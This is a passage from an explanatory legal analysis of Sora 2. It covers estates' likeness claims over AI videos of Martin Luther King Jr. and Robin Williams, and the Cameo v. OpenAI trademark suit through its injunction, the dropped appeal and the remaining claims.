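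### King and Williams under these rules

King lived in Atlanta, so his estate would rely first on the 1982 decision. It would help against anyone selling King videos or using them in advertisements. But the court defined the wrong as using a likeness without consent for financial gain, and a user who posted a free clip of King stealing groceries gained only views. The estate would have a stronger claim against OpenAI, which ran the app as a business, though OpenAI could reply that satirical videos are speech, unlike the plastic busts in the 1982 case. The estate might also have a copyright claim over clips that altered the "I Have a Dream" speech, since it owns the rights to the text.

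Robin Williams lived in California, which protects his likeness until August 2084, and the state's digital-replica rule was already in force when Sora 2 appeared. It is unclear, however, who could sue. Williams left the rights to his likeness to a charity, the Windfall Foundation, and restricted their commercial use for 25 years, until August 2039, according to trust documents that became public in 2015. So even if the videos harmed his daughter Zelda, the right to sue may belong to the foundation, and California's statute gives her no separate remedy for grief.

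It is unclear whether either estate could recover from OpenAI as well as the user. OpenAI's servers generated each video and its feed showed the result to others, which fits the ordinary meaning of "produces" and "makes available". OpenAI could respond that it supplied a general tool and the user chose the person and the scene. It might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for content other people provide. That defense looks weaker for a video OpenAI's own model made than for one a user uploaded, but courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to generative AI. The satire exception would also be hard for OpenAI to apply, because it can depend on the user's purpose, which OpenAI would have to guess from a one-line prompt.

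### Does silence count as permission?

The dead can't record a cameo, so a policy must either allow the use of their likeness by default or require permission. OpenAI allowed it until someone with authority objected. Georgia's court required permission in 1982, at least for merchandise, and California now requires it for realistic replicas, with exceptions. Requiring permission is the better default for the recently dead, because their relatives are alive to be hurt, there is usually someone to ask, and users can still make political points under the satire exception. The case for allowing use without permission grows stronger over time, as grief fades and the person becomes a historical figure.

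People also disagree about whether an estate represents the dead person's wishes or only owns an asset. Williams's trust is good evidence of what he wanted, because he wrote his wishes down. King's estate is weaker evidence of what he wanted, as the truck commercial suggests. A statute could give written instructions priority over heirs' preferences and let close relatives object to degrading videos even when someone else owns the commercial rights.

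Legislators would also need to decide how long protection lasts after death and who makes decisions for dead people without an estate. The version of the NO FAKES Act introduced in April 2025 proposed ten years of protection after death, which rights holders could renew up to a limit of 70 years if they were still actively using the likeness. It would hold toolmakers liable for products designed primarily to make unauthorized replicas of particular people, which probably doesn't describe a general video generator like Sora. A court applying California's law to Sora would have to decide whether a company "produces" a replica when its model makes the video and a user writes the prompt. If it does, OpenAI would have needed consent before the first Robin Williams clip, unless an exception applied, so an opt-out offered eight days after launch would have come too late.

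## The trademark suit over the name Cameo

A Chicago company called Cameo sued OpenAI over the name of Sora's cameo feature. Since 2017 the company, whose legal name is Baron App, Inc., has run a marketplace where customers pay celebrities to record short personal videos. Customers pick a celebrity from the catalog and describe the video they want, such as a birthday greeting or a roast of a relative. Celebrities set their own prices. Kevin O'Leary of the television show *Shark Tank* has made hundreds of these videos at $1,500 or more each, according to Cameo's *Plaintiff’s Complaint for Trademark Infringement, Trademark Dilution, and Unfair Competition* (2025).

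A trademark is a word or symbol that shows buyers which company a product comes from. Cameo holds four US registrations, two for the word in any lettering and two for designs that include it. The registrations cover software and websites for requesting personalized celebrity videos, not every use of the word, so a jeweler can still sell carved brooches as cameos.

The lawsuit, *Baron App v. OpenAI*, is in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Cameo brought six claims under federal and state law, all based on OpenAI's use of the name. It suggested that OpenAI could have called the feature "virtual likeness" or "avatar" instead. Cameo did not ask the court to stop Sora from copying faces and voices. It had sold AI-generated greetings from children's cartoon characters since 2022, so it had little basis to object to AI video in general.

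On October 10, 2025, ten days after Sora's launch, Cameo wrote to OpenAI asking it to rename the feature. OpenAI refused in a letter on October 22. Cameo sued on October 28 and two days later applied for a temporary restraining order (TRO), a short emergency order that lasts until the judge can consider a longer one. Judge Eumi Lee heard argument on November 18 and granted the TRO on November 21. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Application for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gives these dates and her reasons.

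### A brand or a dictionary word

Cameo mainly feared that people would assume it had partnered with OpenAI. OpenAI had announced deals with Walmart, Reddit, The Washington Post and others, so a deal with Cameo would have seemed plausible. Customers pay Cameo because a real person makes the video. If they associated the name with what the company called "AI slop and deepfakes featuring celebrities", they might trust its genuine videos less.

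Cameo alleged both forward confusion, in which buyers attribute the newcomer's product to the older company, and reverse confusion, in which the newcomer is so large that people attribute the older company's product to it. For example, someone who first saw the word "cameo" in Sora might later assume that Cameo's marketplace is an OpenAI service.

Cameo's complaint described a Sora video in which a generated Jake Paul announces that "Cameo is useless now" because Sora can make people say anything. A free imitation of Paul would compete with a paid message from him whatever OpenAI called the feature, so trademark law could protect Cameo from a confusing name but not from this competition.

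An OpenAI spokesperson said the company disagreed "that anyone can claim exclusive ownership over the word 'cameo'" (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Sued for Trademark Infringement Over Sora's 'Cameo' Feature*, 2025). In court OpenAI relied on descriptive fair use, a defense that lets a business describe its own product with an ordinary word that another business has registered. People have long called a brief film role a cameo, and Sora gave its users brief roles in one another's videos.

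Some of Cameo's evidence helps OpenAI. Cameo quoted a *Saturday Night Live* joke about Sora letting users "create cameos of themselves in video" to show that the public was using its brand name for OpenAI's feature. But a viewer who knows "cameo" only as a film term would still understand the line.

### How strong was the mark?

To get the TRO, Cameo had to show that it was likely to win, that it was likely to suffer irreparable harm without an order, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favored it. Most of the argument was about whether Cameo was likely to win. OpenAI did not dispute that it was using an identical word, so Cameo's chances depended on the strength of its mark, the likelihood of confusion and the fair use defense.

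Courts rank marks by how directly they refer to the product:

- A generic mark is the ordinary name of the product and gets no protection.
- A descriptive mark states one of the product's characteristics. It usually gets protection only after the public has come to link it with one company.
- A suggestive mark hints at the product, and buyers need some imagination to make the connection.
- An arbitrary mark is a familiar word with no evident link to the product.
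- A fanciful mark is an invented word.

The same word can fall in different places. "Cameo" would be generic for carved brooches and arbitrary for car tires.

For celebrity videos, Lee found the mark at least suggestive. She relied on one of the company's two word registrations, which the US Patent and Trademark Office had granted without asking for proof that the public already linked the word with Cameo. Under Ninth Circuit law, such a registration counts as initial evidence that a mark is inherently distinctive. Lee found that OpenAI had not yet rebutted that evidence, though it could still challenge her finding with fuller evidence at trial.

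### Would people be confused?

Federal courts in California judge the likelihood of confusion by eight factors, named after the 1979 case *Sleekcraft*. A company does not have to win on all of them. Lee found that five favored Cameo and three favored neither side.

| Factor | Finding | Lee's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the mark | Favored Cameo | At least suggestive, with wide media coverage |
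| Relatedness of the products | Strongly favored Cameo | Both could supply personalized celebrity videos |
| Similarity of the marks | Favored Cameo | The same word, used for related services |
| Care taken by consumers | Favored Cameo | The general public had no real way to check for a partnership |
| Actual confusion | Slightly favored Cameo | Some evidence, but limited in scope |
| Marketing channels | Neutral | Too little evidence about customers and advertising |
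| OpenAI's intent | Neutral | Depended on facts the court did not yet have |
| Expansion into the other's market | Neutral | The products arguably competed already |

Lee's main example was a birthday greeting. A fan could pay a celebrity on Cameo to record one, or have Sora generate one if the celebrity had opened their cameo to other users. Sora's videos were realistic enough that the two greetings might look the same. OpenAI pointed out that its videos of real people carried a Sora watermark. Lee replied that a viewer could see the watermark and still believe the two companies were working together, especially since OpenAI and its users called the videos "cameos".

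She named Jake Paul and Mark Cuban as celebrities who had appeared on both services. Paul is a valid example, but the complaint she cited for this states that Cuban was not on Cameo's marketplace. The mistake has little effect on her reasoning, because Cameo named other people who had used both, including the comedian Ricky Berwick, who had made more than 3,000 videos for its customers.

A more serious weakness is that the greeting represents only some of the videos people made with cameos. Lee acknowledged that Sora could also put someone on a dragon or a pet on the moon. She wrote that "a portion" of the videos were virtually indistinguishable from Cameo's, but didn't estimate how many. If nearly all cameo videos showed users and their friends, few viewers would have had reason to think of a celebrity marketplace.

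Cameo had little evidence that anyone had actually been confused. It offered some social media posts that tagged its accounts by mistake and a handful of other incidents. In one, a user on X asked whether Cuban was "automating" his Cameo account with Sora 2. This comes closest to the company's theory because the user connected the two services, though the post may have been partly a joke. In another, a Sora user wrote to Cameo's customer service because Sora had wrongly classed her as a teenager. She said ChatGPT had given her the email address, so the mix-up may have had more to do with ChatGPT's answer than with the name.

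Lee gave this evidence little weight and noted that companies rarely have much of it so early in a case. A survey asking Sora users who they thought provided the cameo feature would have tested Cameo's claim more directly.

### Why the dictionary did not save OpenAI

To establish fair use, OpenAI had to show that it was using "cameo" only to describe its feature, in good faith and not as a trademark. Lee ruled only on whether the use was descriptive, because failing that requirement was enough to defeat the defense.

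OpenAI defined a cameo as a short video appearance by a person, and cited dictionary definitions that the trademark office had quoted in denial letters in 2017 and 2018. Lee found those definitions narrower than OpenAI's. One was "a brief appearance of a prominent actor or celebrity", as in a scene of a film, but most people can record a cameo without being famous. Another was a short literary or film piece that brings out the character of a person, place or event, and OpenAI had not explained how Sora's feature did that. OpenAI also offered "make a brief appearance, as in a film", but did not show where in the record it came from. Lee thought this definition would not have helped anyway, since the feature was not limited to celebrities or characters briefly appearing in films.

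She added that if people online now use "cameo" for any short video appearance, they may have picked up that meaning from the company. She based this on dictionaries not listing that meaning, which is weak evidence because dictionaries often lag behind usage.

OpenAI has some reason to complain about this part of the ruling. Lee relied on celebrity videos to find confusion, then on videos of everyone else to reject the dictionary definition, even though that definition best fits the clips most likely to be mistaken for Cameo's. The two findings are still compatible, because the defense protects a word used *only* to describe a product, and the definition fits only some of the feature's videos. Courts also allow less room for the defense when other words are available, and OpenAI soon switched to "characters".

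### Harm and the missing bond

Irreparable harm is harm that money could not later repair. Federal law presumes it once a trademark owner shows it is likely to win, although the other side can rebut the presumption. Lee said she would have found irreparable harm even without the presumption, because continued use of the name would lead people to associate Cameo with mass-produced AI videos instead of real celebrity ones.

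OpenAI argued that Cameo's month-long wait after the launch showed there was no emergency, and that any harm was only economic. Lee rejected both arguments because Cameo had sued six days after OpenAI's refusal, and because damage to a reputation can be irreparable. OpenAI also warned that an order would disrupt Sora's launch, but Lee gave this little weight because the disruption would result from OpenAI's own probable infringement.

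A party that wins an early order often has to post a bond, which can compensate its opponent if the order was wrong. OpenAI asked for a "significant" bond but gave no figure and no evidence of its likely costs. Judge Lee set no bond and left the question open for the next stage.

### What OpenAI could no longer do

Lee issued the ban in a separate document, the Northern District of California's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2025). She barred OpenAI from using "Cameo", or any confusingly similar mark such as "Cameos", "CameoVideo" or "Kameo", as the name of a product, service or feature in Sora or a successor video product. The ban extended to marketing, including websites, social media accounts and the App Store, but only in the United States.

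The judge did not restrict the feature itself. Users could still record their faces, let strangers use them, and generate a birthday greeting from Jake Paul. OpenAI could also keep offering the feature for pets and toys under another name. It could probably even have written that someone "makes a cameo" in a friend's video, since the ban covered names rather than every use of the word.

The TRO was due to expire on December 22. At a hearing on December 19, Lee extended it by 45 days because she would not have a decision ready in time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Temporary Ban on ‘Cameo’ Branding Extended in IP Suit* (2025). Counted from the original expiry date, the extension ran to February 5.

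### The February injunction

On February 14, 2026, Lee granted a preliminary injunction, which binds a party while a lawsuit continues but does not decide it. She again barred "cameo" and confusingly similar names for any product, service or feature within Sora, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). The feature was already called "characters", so users would have noticed no difference. The main change for OpenAI was that the ban no longer had a fixed end date and could last until the case ended.

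Lee also probably counted marketing in Cameo's favor in February, after treating it as neutral in November. Her November position was partly due to Cameo submitting some of its evidence too late, and she promised to consider that evidence when she ruled on the injunction. In February she wrote that OpenAI was using "a nearly identical marketing strategy", according to Bloomberg Law. Wong's *OpenAI blocked from using Cameo name for its AI video features* explains that Cameo accused OpenAI of copying how it promoted itself through celebrities, in some cases the same ones. Lee wrote that because of this overlap "the two products may be indistinguishable to the consuming public".

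The judge again rejected OpenAI's fair use argument. The American Bazaar quotes her finding that the name "suggests rather than describes the feature". In November she had called Cameo's own mark suggestive, and she now applied the same idea to OpenAI's use of the word.

It is less clear whether Lee found that OpenAI acted in bad faith. Secure Your Trademark's *Cameo vs. OpenAI*, a trademark vendor's blog post, says the court noted evidence of bad faith. But Lee gave OpenAI's intent no weight in November, and Wong's report on the February order mentions no such finding, so the blog's claim needs better support.

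Lee's finding that Cameo was "likely to succeed" is a prediction based on partial evidence. In November she took her facts from Cameo's complaint and sworn statements, before either side could gather much evidence from the other. At trial Cameo would have to prove confusion, and OpenAI could bring surveys, witnesses and a better-supported account of what "cameo" means. Early success in such cases does not guarantee a final win. Barceló (2026) explains in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* that in *Yuga Labs v. Ripps*, a 2025 dispute over digital collectibles, the Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned a judgment for a trademark owner because the owner had not established confusion as a matter of law.

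Barceló also concludes from the Cameo case that companies should have lawyers check a new feature's name before launch instead of leaving it to the marketing department. He describes the TRO as a classic case of reverse confusion, but Lee concentrated on forward confusion and mentioned reverse confusion mainly in a footnote.

### The dropped appeal and the claims that remained

OpenAI gave notice on March 11 that it would appeal the injunction to the Ninth Circuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Taking Trademark Suit ‘Cameo’ Label Ban to Ninth Circuit* (2026). On March 24 it announced that it was closing Sora. It asked to drop the appeal on April 16, citing the closure, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Drops Appeal of ‘Cameo’ Trademark Ban After Sora Shutdown* (2026). The appeals court therefore never reviewed Lee's view of the word. A week later, in a separate case, another judge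 in the same district barred OpenAI from using the name "io" for AI devices while that lawsuit continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026).

Closing Sora did not by itself end Cameo's lawsuit, because Cameo had asked for damages and a share of OpenAI's profits as well as an order barring OpenAI from using the name. OpenAI had used the name for more than seven weeks before the temporary restraining order, and Cameo would still have to show how much it had lost or OpenAI had earned from that use.

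Cameo had also claimed dilution, which Lee did not address in November. Dilution law protects a famous mark from uses that weaken its distinctiveness or damage its reputation, even when nobody is confused about the source of a product. But the owner must show that the general public across the country knows the mark. OpenAI asked Lee to dismiss the claim, arguing that Cameo's mark was far from famous enough.

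In *The Cameo Battle*, Ellis (2026) sets out OpenAI's argument that Cameo's trademark was not famous. Cameo had made about ten million sales, had millions of social media followers and pointed to mentions on three television shows. OpenAI compared it with Pinterest, which had failed to prove fame in an earlier case despite having 25 million monthly users. Ellis notes that courts usually reserve fame for brands such as Coca-Cola and Nike.

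OpenAI's position looks stronger here than it did on infringement. Cameo's reverse confusion theory assumes that many people will hear of OpenAI's cameos before they hear of Cameo, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nearly everyone knows its name. A company may argue both in the same lawsuit, but persuading the court of one makes the other harder to prove.

Law360's page of reports on the case, *Baron App, Inc. d/b/a/ Cameo v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*, lists no ruling on the dilution claim, no settlement and no trial. The newest report listed is about the February injunction. The page omits Law360's own April story on the dropped appeal, so it is weak evidence that nothing else has happened.
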